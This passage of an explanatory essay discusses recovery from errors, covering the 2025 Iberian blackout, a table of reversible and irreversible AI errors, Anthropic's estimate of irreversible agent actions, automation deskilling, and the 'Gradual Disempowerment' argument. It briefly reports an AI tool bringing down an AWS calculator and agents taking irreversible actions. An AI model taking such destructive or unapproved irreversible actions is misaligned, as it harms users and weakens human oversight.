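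Rooftop solar panels made the islands harder to control. Operators could not monitor or adjust most of the panels, and if many start generating when power returns to a line, a small island can suddenly have too much power.

The recovery was still fast for a collapse of this size, and pv Europe reports that the expert panel credited the restoration procedures and fallback plans. The way Spain restarted also depended on help from France. France could help only because automatic protection had cut the lines between the two countries before the collapse could spread. For a company, the equivalent of France's grid is a backup that its AI agents have no permission to alter.

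The panel recommends realistic black-start tests at least every three years. Digital Substation notes that plants should also repeat them after significant changes to voltage controls or protection. The panel also recommends that grid operators and power companies train together every three years and have at least 24 hours of voice communication that does not depend on public networks. Similarly, an organisation that has never restored its systems from a backup has little reason to trust its recovery plan.

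Restoring the grid did not undo all the harm. Sizzltek wiki's *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, reports at least seven deaths in Spain and an employers' estimate of €1.6 billion in losses.

### Which AI errors can be undone

The errors that AI systems could cause differ in what recovery requires and in how much remains lost afterwards.

| Error or loss | How people can recover | What may stay lost |
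|---|---|---|
| Faulty software change | Return to the previous version | Sales or payments affected in the meantime |
| Deleted data | Restore a working backup | Anything added since the backup |
| Leaked data | Replace passwords and card numbers | Privacy of facts that cannot change |
| Published model weights | No reliable way to withdraw them | Control over who uses the model |
| Human skill | Practise, or learn from someone who still has it | Knowledge that nobody wrote down |
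| Human influence over institutions | Use votes, laws and strikes while they still work | Possibly the means of recovery itself |

Speed of response matters most in the first two rows. If an engineer reverses a bad change in five minutes instead of an hour, fewer customers are affected. The AWS cost calculator that an AI tool brought down in 2025 came back after 13 hours.

Deleted data can be lost permanently just because no one restores it in time. A company that keeps backups for 30 days can recover a file on day 29 but may be unable to on day 31. An automated check that detected the missing file within a day would leave almost the whole month to recover it.

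Most of the protection for private data has to come before a leak, because a patient can't change a past diagnosis the way a bank can cancel a stolen card number. The same applies to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can keep a copy and retrain it to remove safeguards. Publication may be a good decision, since it lets outsiders study and improve the model. But if it turns out to be a mistake, the developer can't correct it by reacting quickly, so the delay from a slow approval step is small compared with the harm it might prevent.

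Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the 998,481 agent actions in its sample were irreversible, or roughly 8,000 actions. Most were probably harmless, because an email that can't be recalled may still be correct. If one in a thousand of those 8,000 actions were seriously wrong, the sample would contain about eight permanent errors.

Even a small share of irreversible actions adds up over a long task. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. In practice, these actions are concentrated in certain kinds of work, since an agent that answers customers sends far more emails than one that edits code.

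The 0.8% figure is uncertain because Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often go back to an earlier version, so the share could rise as agents take on more work in finance, medicine or customer service. The company also warns that a single error can have significant consequences even where risky actions are rare.

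### Skills that fade while automation works

Recovery often depends on people who can take over from the automation. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation tends to erode the skills they need to do this. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where computers handled routine control and operators stepped in when something went wrong.

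An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has only watched a screen for years may behave like a beginner after taking manual control. Operators usually take over because something unusual has happened, which is when they need more skill than usual.

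Operators who take over from automation also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's current state. Someone who takes over suddenly from a computer doesn't have time to do this. A reviewer can learn the background during a long approval step, but not from an urgent alert about an agent that has been running unattended for 40 minutes.

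The loss of skill may get worse with the next generation of supervisors. The first people to supervise an automated plant learned by running it themselves, but their successors may never get that experience. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen applies this to AI agents and expects the loss to stay hidden for a while, because today's supervisors still have the skills they built before they used agents.

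*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help them spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

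This is a worrying drop for such a short period, particularly among experienced doctors. But the study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. The study also did not test whether the doctors' detection rate would recover after a period without AI.

Lost skill matters less if the automation becomes so reliable that nobody needs to take over. Few drivers could repair their own gearbox, and most never have to. Friedrichsen doubts that AI agents based on language models will become that reliable. Whether or not they do, people need practice as long as a company's emergency plan relies on them to take over.

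Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so training should also cover general strategies. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

Practice cannot help operators with failures that unfold within seconds and without warning. Bainbridge concluded that these require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that engineers should not build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. For somewhat slower failures, well-practised manual responses can "buy time" while the operator works out what is wrong.

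### Losing influence without a sudden collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of economies, governments and cultures even if AI improves gradually and no AI system tries to seize power.

The argument starts with why these institutions serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people to do the work. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. A government that depends on taxing workers has a reason to care whether they can work and whether they will accept its rule.

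If AI can do most jobs better or more cheaply, this dependence weakens. Workers lose wages and spending power, and a strike achieves little if the employer can run without the strikers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to represent its citizens. Companies find it hard to hold back because a rival that hands more decisions to AI may outperform them. They can then use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to resist.

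This resembles the argument about inertia. Institutions needed human work, and people's influence was partly a by-product of that need. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence".

"Gradual Disempowerment" calls the possible loss of human influence "effectively irreversible" because people would be losing the tools they would need to reverse it. Spain could restart its grid with power from France, but if people lost influence everywhere, no unaffected country would be left to help.

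A serious reply to this is that people can keep political influence without supplying labour. Pensioners do little paid work, yet in many democracies they defend their benefits effectively because they vote. Norway has earned large revenues from oil for decades and has remained a democracy. If AI systems reliably follow people's instructions, citizens could also use them to detect the loss of influence and draft laws to stop it. A slow change would give them several elections to act.

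Kulveit and colleagues do not think obedient AI would be enough. An obedient system can still help its owner lobby against everyone else. Pensioners and Norwegians also live in economies that need other people's work, so neither example shows what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed.

The reply is stronger against the claim that the loss would be permanent. The loss would be permanent only if elections, courts, public protest and every other route to reform failed before people could use any of them to repair the others. Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures in that direction but do not show that all these routes would close. Norway had democratic institutions before it had oil money, which suggests safeguards are more likely to last if people establish them while they still have bargaining power.

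A loss like this could take years or decades, so a time margin counted in seconds is the wrong measure. People would have time to react, but each year's change might seem tolerable until their means of reversing it were too weak. Labour's share of income and the share of tax revenue from wages would be more useful warning signs, though neither measures political influence directly, since a country can protect the rights of people who do not work. A public agency could also test whether its staff can still run an essential service for a week without AI, much as a power station tests its black start.
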